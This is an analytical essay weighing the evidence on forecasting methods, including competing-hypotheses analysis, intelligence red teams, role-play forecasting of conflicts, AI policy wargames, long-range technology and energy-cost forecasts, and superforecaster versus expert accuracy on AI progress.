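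The problem supplied all the numbers, so the researchers could calculate the right answer with Bayes' rule. This multiplies each tribe's share of the population by the chance that one of its members would have exactly those characteristics. Scaled to add up to 100%, the results were 8% for the Acanda, 15% for the Bango, 46% for the Conda and 31% for the Dengo. The characteristics alone fit the Acanda slightly better than the Conda, but only 5% of the population are Acanda, so they are the least likely tribe. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses has no step for base rates, so an analyst who follows it closely could easily miss the effect of population share.

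| | Trained in the method and using it | No training |
|---|---|---|
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average gap between the analyst's probability and the right one | 26 points | 21 points |
| Match between the analyst's ranking of the tribes and the right one (1 is perfect) | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Match between the analyst's ratings of how useful each clue was and its real usefulness (1 is perfect) | 0.68 | 0.17 |

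The trained group did slightly worse on consistency and accuracy, but with 25 people in each group, both differences could be due to chance. The results are good evidence against a large benefit and weak evidence of harm.

The method made people much better at recognising which clues were useful, but this didn't improve their probability estimates. Untrained analysts who were better at spotting useful clues also gave more accurate probabilities, but among trained analysts the two skills were almost unrelated. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the crude scoring rule interfered, because it reduces each clue to 0, −1 or −2 and ignores evidence that supports an explanation.

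Like Tetlock's experts when they used scenarios, both groups gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. When the same analysts judged only whether the detainee came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to about 100%.

Estimates that don't add up to 100% are easy to correct afterwards. The researchers replaced each analyst's four numbers with the closest set that did, so that 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This reduced the average error by 35%, from 23 points to 15, and left almost no difference between the two groups. Dividing each number by the total worked slightly better, with an error of 13 points. Averaging the adjusted numbers of all 50 analysts brought the error down to 9 points, 61% below the original. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts. Giving more weight to analysts whose original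 numbers were more consistent didn't help.

These gains look less impressive when compared with ignoring the evidence and answering 25% for every tribe, which would have been off by 13.5 points on average, less than a typical analyst even after the adjustment. The adjustment mostly moved the analysts' estimates into a sensible range. The average of all 50 analysts' estimates did beat the 25% benchmark, and averaging also improved the ranking of the tribes, which would not happen if the estimates were random. So the analysts had learned something from the evidence, but individually very little.

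The study is grade B. It used one problem, whose right answer assumes that the 12 characteristics are unrelated to each other within each tribe. Defenders of the method would say that real intelligence is never so neat. Mandel and colleagues reply that a technique that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. That isn't quite conclusive, because the method is partly meant to make analysts think of explanations they had missed, and the researchers supplied the full list. Other evidence is sparse. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Lehner and others in which the method reduced non-analysts' tendency to favour their first explanation but had no effect on analysts.

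### Intelligence agencies and armies

On 4 October 1973, US intelligence agencies judged in a joint report that a major Arab–Israeli war was unlikely in the immediate future. Egypt and Syria attacked two days later. William Colby, the head of the CIA, wanted a permanent way of challenging the agencies' consensus, and officials tried using a devil's advocate at least three times over the next year. Most managers disliked the idea of making the role permanent. They thought it was artificial and pushed people towards extreme positions, and that policymakers wouldn't know what to do with a second opinion that nobody held. In February 1975 one of Colby's deputies proposed a compromise, with devil's advocates mainly for papers that were controversial or on which a mistake would have serious consequences. There is no record that Colby acted on it.

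The episode provides no evidence about accuracy, but the compromise was sensible. Most consensus judgments are right, so someone who criticized every paper would usually be wrong, and readers would soon learn to ignore the criticism.

The best-known exercise with a second team followed in 1976, when government analysts (Team A) and outside experts (Team B) reviewed the same questions about Soviet forces. On Soviet air defences and missile accuracy, the two sides worked together constructively and attracted little attention. A third Team B panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, took on the much vaguer subject of Soviet objectives. It wrote a long attack on the analysts, which was promptly leaked. Heuer later said that the 1976 exercise brought to mind "predictable failure and entrenched warfare".

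The contrast suggests that a second team does better with a narrow, technical question than with a broad political one. But there were only three exercises, and the teams differed in their members as well as their subjects. The choice of members can also determine the result in advance. In 2005 a US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction called for more contrarian analysis, but criticised the 1976 exercise because its contrarians had only taken a harder line.

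The evidence for military red teams is much the same. Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, argues that the US Army should put trained red-team members in every division, brigade and battalion and have them take part in planning from start to finish. Oren found only 235 red-team positions in the Army, including the reserves, in September 2024. The Army stopped funding its main red-team school, at Fort Leavenworth, in 2021 and spent the $2.5 million on other things.

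Oren says that trained red teams improve mission success, but the article rests on Army doctrine, historical cases and interviews, which is grade D evidence. One case is the 1989 invasion of Panama, where a retired general credits the 7th Infantry Division's success to good analysis of the enemy. The United States was so much stronger than Panama that it would probably have won anyway. Another case is the deception before the 1944 Normandy landings, when an imaginary army kept German forces near Calais. It worked because Allied planners understood how German commanders thought, which shows the value of seeing things as an opponent does, but it isn't an example of a red team finding a fault in its own side's plan. Both operations succeeded, and a fair assessment would also need operations that failed despite a red team and operations that succeeded without one.

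### Why a prevented failure leaves no score

The evidence is weak partly because acting on a red team's warning can make the warning look wrong. Suppose the bus company's red team says there is a 60% chance that the new buses will stand idle because the grid connection is late. The company hires temporary generators, and the buses run on time. The usual score for the red team's forecast is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. A colleague who said 10% would get 0.01, although the company would have been in trouble if it had relied on that forecast. The red team could instead forecast what will happen if the company does nothing, but nobody can check that forecast once the company has hired the generators.

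It is just as easy to make the opposite error and credit a red team when a plan succeeds. Most plans work reasonably well without a red team, so most plans reviewed by a useless one will also succeed.

An organisation could test reviews by randomly choosing which plans get one and comparing the failure rates. If 20% of plans fail without a review and 15% fail with one, it would need about 900 plans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An army has enough battalions and training exercises to attempt something like this, but a company that approves 20 large projects a year has too few.

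Smaller organisations can measure parts of a red team's work. The red team can forecast things the organisation can't influence, such as when the grid operator will finish its substation, and the organisation can score those forecasts like any others. Someone outside the team can also plant mistakes in a practice plan, such as a wrong delivery time or a missing permit, and count how many the red team finds compared with an ordinary reviewer given the same number of hours. This test would give a result within a week, but it wouldn't show whether the team notices dangers that nobody has thought of.

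## Role-play and tabletop exercises

When an army's red team plays the enemy in a war game, it acts out a conflict instead of criticising a plan. Role-play can also produce forecasts. People play the sides in a dispute and argue until they reach a decision, which the organiser uses as the forecast of how the real dispute will end. In experiments by two closely linked researchers, these forecasts were right about twice as often as people's opinions. Many tabletop exercises about AI also use roles, but for purposes other than forecasting.

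### Acting out a pay dispute

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) based a role-play on a real strike by nurses who were angry that other hospital staff had received a much larger pay rise. The 110 participants, mostly students, formed 22 groups of two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. They read their own role, then a description of the dispute. The two sides arranged their own meetings and could talk in private, but had to accept the mediator if they had no deal after 30 minutes.

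Most groups took 45 minutes to an hour. The groups then chose from a list of three decisions, picking the one they had reached or thought they would have reached with more time. Eighteen of the 22 groups (82%) picked the decision that the real nurses and managers had agreed on.

Green estimates that writing the description of a conflict takes about 40 hours. Each play-through with six students then costs about as much as an hour of an expert's time, so the description and ten play-throughs together cost the equivalent of about 50 expert hours.

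### Role-players against game theorists

Green compared three ways of forecasting six real conflicts, most of them disguised. One group read about a conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list, and another acted it out. Green also wrote to 558 game theorists, who study mathematically how opponents choose their moves, and 21 of them sent forecasts. The first group was right 28% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the role-players 64%. Picking at random would have been right 27% of the time.

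The game theorists were more accurate than unaided judgment only because of one case, in which a drug company's board had to decide about one of its drugs and no opponent took part. They were right 84% of the time in that case, and role-players 76%. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) excluded it and found that game theorists were right 28% of the time in the other five cases, no better than chance, compared with 61% for role-players.

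Critics suggested that the conflicts didn't suit game theory. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast before. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight conflicts in which the sides interacted.

| Conflict | Random pick | Students' opinions | Game theorists | Role-play |
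|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players claim a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telecoms company tries to take over a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's managers argue over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
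| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play produced more accurate forecasts than game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen about once in 256 times if the two were equally accurate. Game theorists with more than five years' experience were no more accurate than newer ones. Green and Armstrong had asked 77 academics, students, managers and mediators beforehand what accuracy they expected, and the typical guess was higher for game theorists (50%) than for role-players (40%).

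The result is better evidence about how well game theorists forecast than about game theory itself. In the first study, the game theorists spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and Green found no evidence that they had built formal models.

### Imagining the other side is not enough

Across the nine conflicts in *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011), acting out a conflict led to more accurate forecasts than thinking through each side's view. Negotiators and analysts often hear that they should think through the other side's view, which is much easier than finding people to act out a dispute. Second-year students who thought through each side's view were right 33% of the time, and naval postgraduates, whom the researchers counted as experts, were right 31% of the time. A random pick would have been right 28% of the time, and groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60%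 of the time.

A likely reason is that the outcome of a dispute depends on a series of reactions, such as an offer, an angry refusal and a smaller demand. Someone thinking alone has to guess each reaction, but a group playing the roles produces them by arguing. Roles also change how people see the facts. Green describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which people took the role of lawyer for one side or the other, read the same case, and disagreed about what a fair judgment would be. Real opponents are biased in the same way, so this bias probably makes a role-play more realistic.

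The same bias could harm a player's own forecasts. Someone who has spent an afternoon defending the union may overestimate its chances. An organiser who wants to know what the players themselves think should therefore ask them before handing out the roles.

### Reasons for caution

Eight conflicts is a small sample, however many groups acted them out. The most common role-play outcome was correct in seven of them, but a method that is right only half the time could do that well with some luck. Green also recruited participants for each method separately, mostly from available classes, instead of assigning them at random. For these reasons the evidence is grade D, although the gap between methods is much larger than in most studies of judgment.

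The researchers also had close ties. Of the 158 role-plays in Green's 2002 study, 119 came from earlier experiments by Armstrong and colleagues. Armstrong then arranged for the journal to accept the paper in advance, provided Green answered the reviewers' serious concerns. One concern was that the researchers expected role-play to do best and might have passed that expectation on to participants. Armstrong replied that the game theorists had the stronger reason to try hard, because they knew their names would appear in print.

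The fixed lists of outcomes are another weakness. Someone who knows how a dispute ended will include the right answer, which a forecaster might leave out. Players also saw the options before they began, which may have steered them. The lists for the nurses' strike and the football dispute were written before those conflicts ended, and role-players still did well on both (82% and 60%), so hindsight doesn't fully explain the results. But when five outsiders compared the lists with the real outcomes, most thought no option fully matched what had happened in three conflicts, including the nurses' strike.

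Some methods that need fewer resources than role-play may be nearly as accurate. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, people who used structured analogies were right 45% of the time. They listed similar past conflicts and how those conflicts ended, which is a form of the reference-class reasoning that the Good Judgment Project taught.

Armstrong invited people who believe in game theory to repeat the experiments, and Green (2002) did the same in *Embroiled in a conflict*. No known independent team has repeated them with new conflicts. The nearest independent experiment, *Wisdom of group forecasts* (Önkal, Sayım and Lawrence, 2012), used sales figures. The researchers randomly assigned 39 MBA students to 13 groups of three, and each group had to agree on forecasts for 20 invented products. In seven groups, the members played a forecaster, a marketing director and a production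 director. Those groups' forecasts were off by 10.4% on average and the other groups' by 11.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The roles did change how the groups behaved. Groups with roles left a computer's forecast unchanged 33% of the time, compared with 8% for groups without roles. The experiment is grade B, but we can learn little from it about conflicts, because the right answer didn't depend on what the players decided.

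### Why one play-through is not a probability

Armstrong describes role-plays of a negotiation between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley over a journal's royalties. The role-plays gave a 42% chance of the contract being cancelled, compared with 12% from unaided opinions. The contract was cancelled. An organiser who ran the role-play only once would probably have seen the two sides agree, and might have dismissed the risk of cancellation.

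A single run of a game is a poor basis for a forecast, even if the game copies reality perfectly. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, both in the world and in the game. A forecaster who says 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.16. A forecaster who runs the game once and treats the result as certain will be wrong whenever the game and the world differ, which happens 32% of the time. The expected score is then 0.32, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. Running the game ten times and forecasting the share of runs in which the event happened gives an expected score of 0.176.

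If the true chance is p and the organiser runs the game n times, the expected score is p(1 − p)(1 + 1/n), so most of the benefit comes from the first few repetitions. But a few runs can easily miss an unlikely outcome. An outcome with a 20% chance in each run has a 41% chance of never appearing in four runs and an 11% chance of never appearing in ten.

Repeating a biased role-play can't correct its bias. Only 4 of the 14 groups that played the Dutch artists' dispute reached the real decision, in which the government gave in, although most reached a similar one. Another hundred groups would probably have confirmed the wrong answer.

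People are also more likely to remember a single play-through that came true than one that didn't. Before a change in New Zealand's electricity market in 1999, the power company Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of competing generators. The executives ignored the result because the behaviour in the exercise was so unlike what they expected of the real market. A manager later told Green that the exercise had correctly predicted the future, as the company found out "to our cost". This is grade D evidence, since nobody collects the exercises that were wrong.

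### Games about AI

In a wargame, opposing teams make moves, and rules or an umpire decide the results. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through a crisis, often in assigned roles. Intelligence Rising, which began in 2018, has features of both. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it usually has four teams, which play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four or five hours. One lesson Axios drew from playing was that AI could develop in very different ways.

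*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) supports games of this kind and cites Green and Armstrong as evidence that role-play can forecast better than opinion. It also warns that a game may produce no new insights, or irrelevant ones. Their results don't transfer easily to games about AI. The nurses and their managers faced one decision and the players knew the options, whereas a game about an AI race covers many decisions over several years. Its designers also have to decide how fast the technology improves, which is one of the things a forecaster would most like to know. One player of a similar game wished the outcome depended less on the organiser's quick rulings.

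*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the format of RAND's Day After AGI exercises, in which participants work through a crisis under someone playing the US National Security Advisor. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most tasks. In the paper's scenario, China announces a $200 billion effort to build AGI within a year, while a US company says it already has AGI and asks for help. The six groups that played it saw a need for ways to check such technical claims and to make decisions much faster.

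*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions on a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. The 119 participants in the pandemic sessions, who were officials, analysts and other experts, gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Their recommendations depended on a few judgments, such as whether AI makes biological weapons somewhat easier to build or changes the threat completely.

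Identifying the judgments a policy depends on is useful because an organisation can then ask forecasters about them. But the priorities are the opinions of people who had just spent two hours on a pandemic scenario. Tetlock's experts came to believe too strongly in scenarios after working through them, and these participants could have done the same.

These exercises also lack the opposing players who seem to have made Green's role-plays accurate. Everyone sits on the same American committee, and the organisers write what China or the virus does. The exercise might help to predict what such a committee would recommend, since role-players did well on the drug company's board, where there was no opponent either, but it can't show how China would respond.

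Rich Girven, who helps run RAND's exercises, wrote after 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that its centre has run hundreds of simulations. Governments hold similar events. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, is based on a full day of scenario exercises that CIGI hosted with the federal government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025.

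No known exercise about AI has recorded players' probabilities before and after a game and scored them once the outcomes were known. The evidence that players learn something is therefore mostly reports from the players and organisers, which is grade D. The 52 runs lasted two hours each and took more than 1,400 player hours, so they filled about 700 places. The organisers could have run a trial about as large as some of the Good Judgment Project's yearly comparisons by asking every player for the same few forecasts at the start and the end, and giving a randomly chosen group the same briefing without the game.

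## Whether the gains carry over to forecasts of technology

No known trial has randomly assigned people to a training method and then scored their forecasts of technology. Nearly all the trials that score forecasts are about world politics, and few exercises about AI collect forecasts that can be scored. The evidence on whether the gains carry over is therefore indirect, and comes mostly from the records of experts and superforecasters who were not assigned to training.

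The newest evidence for training still concerns geopolitics. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), researchers randomly assigned people to either a lesson of about 30 minutes or popular articles about forecasting that gave no tips on accuracy. The trained group was more accurate by 0.56 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen trained person would beat an untrained one about two times in three. This effect is similar to the one in the Good Judgment Project's best year. The new trial, which is grade A, guards against a placebo effect better than the project's trials did because its control group also had something to read.

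Tests closer to technology provide weaker evidence. Hubbard's analysts forecast events in the technology industry well, but they were not randomly assigned to training. In one pilot study, forecasters briefed on the policies, economic conditions and social factors that could shape a technology gave wider ranges than forecasters without help. Experts' ranges are often too narrow, so this is probably an improvement, but it is a grade C result at best because it concerns the width of the ranges, not their accuracy.

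### Why technology questions are harder

The project's lesson began with a reference class. To forecast a clash in the South China Sea, people could count how many past four-month periods had included one. In 2022, someone forecasting when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, had no earlier case to count. They could note that no AI system had won one, look at how long AI had taken to master chess, or look at how fast scores on easier maths tests were rising. These approaches give very different answers.

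Feedback on technology forecasts is also slow. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023 only 69 had clear answers (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for about three and a half months on average, so its forecasters got scores many times a year.

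Small mistakes about how fast a technology is growing also compound, so one that hardly matters on a typical tournament question can ruin a long-range forecast. Suppose the computing power used to train AI models doubles every six months, and a forecaster thinks it doubles every year. After three months the forecast is 16% too low. After three years the forecaster expects an eightfold rise, but the real rise is 64-fold.

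Extending the current trend is risky too. *Technological Forecasting*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that steady exponential growth looks the same as the early part of an S-shaped curve that later levels off. Predicting where a trend will stop is also hard. Energy models often assumed a minimum price for solar power, and real prices repeatedly fell below it.

### Reviews of long-range forecasts

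Several researchers have checked the accuracy of old technology forecasts. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features, and only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall, but experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late.

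Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions about technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each had come true, with partial credit for near misses. The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also describe a review of forecasts made in 1967 for 2000 and a check of 18 predictions about mental health care made in 1981. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* covers 40 breakthroughs that MIT Technology Review predicted. The results vary widely.

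| Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues' collection | 10 years or less | The event happened close to the forecast year | 38–39% |
| The same collection | 11 years or more | The same | 14% |
| Military technology for 2020 | 20–30 years | A working system existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% |
| Computers and communications in 2000 | 33 years | Judged correct | About 80% |
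| Other technology in 2000 | 33 years | Judged correct | Below about 50% |
| Mental health care in 2011 | 30 years | The prediction was right | 72% |
| MIT Technology Review's breakthroughs | 10–15 years | Sales of more than $10 billion | 10% |

Much of the variation comes from how each study defined success. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the forecast horizon in either direction, so a technology predicted in 1996 to arrive in 2020 had to arrive between about 2013 and 2027. If it arrived in 2005, the forecast would fail their test but pass Kott and Perconti's, which set no earliest date. The gap between 14% and 76% is therefore weak evidence of which forecasters were better.

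Kott and Perconti's figure doesn't measure calibration either, because they removed the sources' caveats, changing "possible if research goes well" to "will be available". Their list included both a forecast of laser weapons on combat aircraft and a forecast that there would be none, so some failures were inevitable. They also didn't count important technologies that all five sources missed, so someone who predicted 20 likely developments and missed the one that changed warfare would look very accurate.

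Open Philanthropy looked for reviews of this kind and found only a few, all with serious limitations (*How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*). The only result that several reviews share is that forecasts about computing are more accurate than others. In Kott and Perconti's review, accuracy averaged 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. The review of the 1967 forecasts suggests that computers were already improving steadily by then, so forecasters could extend a trend. The reviews get a grade of D. Nobody knows whether training helped any of these forecasters.

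### Forecasts of energy costs

Forecasts of costs are easier to score than forecasts of breakthroughs because costs are numbers with dates. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' forecasts with those of four simple models that extend past costs, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The six technologies were nuclear power, solar panels, onshore and offshore wind, and two kinds of equipment for making hydrogen (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*).

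The models' 90% ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the real cost, and the models' middle forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods overestimated costs in five of the six cases. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by the researchers' institutions, warns against concluding that models always beat experts, since the comparison covered few technologies and at most ten years.

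Training might fix some of this, because the experts' ranges were too narrow, and calibration practice corrects that fault most reliably. But wider ranges would not correct cost estimates that were far too high.

Wind power shows why the models erred too. Many rely on a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total production doubles. At a rate of 15%, a $100 cost falls to $61 after three doublings, and at 40% it falls to $22. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that the rate for onshore wind averaged 35–46% over five recent years, two to four times the long-term trend. Most experts hadn't expected this, and a model fitted to the long-term trend would have missed it as well.

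It may be better to ask experts to classify a technology. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much it had to be adapted to each site. They then took the learning rate from past technologies with similar ratings. When they tested the method on solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, it gave cost ranges that overlapped 83–100% with the real costs. The researchers already knew those costs, and a wide range overlaps easily, so this doesn't prove that the method works on new technologies. But it follows the same logic as the Good Judgment Project's lesson, since experts choose the reference class and the learning rate comes from past data.

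### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The best comparison between skilled forecasters and specialists on AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The 169 participants answered 172 questions, some about events as late as 2100. By 2025, 38 of the questions had settled, and the institute compared the forecasts with the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

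Both groups were far too cautious in their AI forecasts. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome. MATH contains competition maths problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
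| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Rapid progress in the same kind of AI model lay behind all four results, so the evidence is closer to that of a single question on which the specialists gave the outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results had been independent, they would have been about 65 times more likely under the specialists' forecasts than under the superforecasters'.

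On green technology, the superforecasters' more cautious forecasts were more accurate than the specialists'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists also expected more progress than the superforecasters in AI, where they were more accurate because progress was fast.

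Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so taking the median, at least, seems to work on technology. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast didn't beat the trend rule either.

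Accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with people's views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so being right about a test score in 2024 is little help in deciding whose century-long forecasts to believe. Good average accuracy can also hide errors in the fields that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports an analysis, published in October 2026, of about a million settled questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

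### The continuing panel on AI

The institute now surveys a larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the design, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Many of the panel's questions won't resolve for years, but AI systems have already reached one of the levels the panel forecast and come close to another.

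In the panel's fourth survey, which the institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts forecast the best score that AI would reach by 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached the median forecast.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In one question, participants forecast the length of the longest software tasks, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI model could complete 80% of the time. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. At the time of the survey, the best model could manage tasks of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5, or one doubling about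 every seven months. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts. Between the first and eighth surveys, their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, while the experts' average rose by 0.20. They now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters put a 50% chance on advanced AI by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*. The panel's superforecasters now give a median of 2047 for artificial general intelligence. The two forecasts used different definitions and different people, so part of the shift may not be a change of mind.

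Shorter-range forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast close on most tests. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, and the best result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, scores started at 24.5%, forecasters expected 60% and the best model reached 72.6%. The only large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. These forecasters had just seen scores climb and were predicting only about a year ahead.

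AI researchers' survey forecasts have had mixed accuracy over longer periods. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their forecasts of milestones with what happened. The researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs by 2026, but it did so in 2021. They correctly predicted that it would write a passable high school history essay in 2023.

### Coding speed, where people expected too much

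Forecasts of how much AI helps its users have erred in the other direction. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. They listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI tools on that task.

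The tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Economists asked to forecast the result expected a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts expected 38%.

Earlier experiments were a misleading reference class. Two had found that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster, and the experts' forecasts fell between these figures. But the tasks in those experiments were artificial. In one, people wrote a very basic web server, which is very different from fixing a fault in a million lines of familiar code. Someone who followed the advice to start from past cases could reasonably have made this mistake.

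Experience didn't correct the error, and after the study the programmers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. They had never seen their own times compared, so they lacked the feedback that calibration practice provides.

The result applies to AI tools from early 2025, and later measurements are less certain. METR (2026) reported in February that ten of the original programmers now took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, it was 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates probably understate the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept tasks out of the study for that reason. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people from taking part.

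In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have remembered that people in the 2025 trial overestimated the gain, much as Friedman's officials became less certain after reading about other officials' overconfidence. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work.

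### Base rates when progress is fast

The Good Judgment Project's lesson worked mostly by reducing noise, and this benefit could well carry over. Taking medians improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament, which suggests that individual forecasts contained a lot of scatter that a lesson might also reduce. Averaging doesn't remove errors that nearly everyone shares, such as expecting AI to improve too slowly or solar panels to stay too expensive. These shared errors are a form of bias, which the lesson hardly reduced even on geopolitical questions.

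The training could even make people underestimate technological change more, because it draws them towards the status quo. The project's volunteers overestimated the chance of change, so it made sense to teach them to start from how often such changes happen. But most forecasters in 2022 underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters, who use reference classes more than other people do, underestimated it most.

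The damage may not show in an overall score. Suppose there are 40 questions, of which four are about AI milestones that are reached and 36 are about events that don't happen. Someone who says 5% every time gets a Brier score of 0.09, while someone who says 25% every time gets 0.11, which is worse. On the four AI questions, though, the first person scores 0.90 and the second 0.56. An organisation that cares mainly about AI would be better off with the second person, despite their worse overall score.

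The tournament doesn't prove that base rates caused the superforecasters' errors. Nobody randomly assigned people to use them, and the specialists may have done better because they knew more about AI. Defenders of the lesson can also argue that people chose the wrong base rate. Suppose the best score on a test is 50%, after yearly rises of 8, 14 and 18 points, and the question is whether it will pass 60% next year. The base rate is zero if forecasters count the years in which any system passed 60%, but two in three if they count the years in which the score rose by more than 10 points. Both are reference classes, but the second better fits the lesson's H, which stands for historical trends.

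The scored records mostly support this reply. Simple models beat experts on energy costs, quantitative methods did best in Fye and colleagues' review, and individual forecasters in the tournament couldn't beat a rule that extended the trend. But the Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rule's success partly to unlikely events that didn't happen and to quantities that change slowly. The rule's success is therefore weak evidence that it would have predicted an olympiad gold medal, for which there is no trend to extend. A trend can also speed up, as it did for wind power, and then the forecaster has to decide whether to extend the trend from the last year or the last ten.

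The institute's panel of about 390 experts and superforecasters could test the two readings of the lesson. Splitting it at random would give two groups about as large as the Good Judgment Project's. One group would learn to count past cases and the other to extend trends, and both would forecast test scores, prices and product releases three months ahead. The results would show which lesson works better on technology, but showing whether either beats no training would require a third group that gets no lesson.

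Technology forecasts do not all err in the same direction. Teaching people to expect faster change would have improved their forecasts of the olympiad but worsened their forecasts of hydrogen prices and coding speed.

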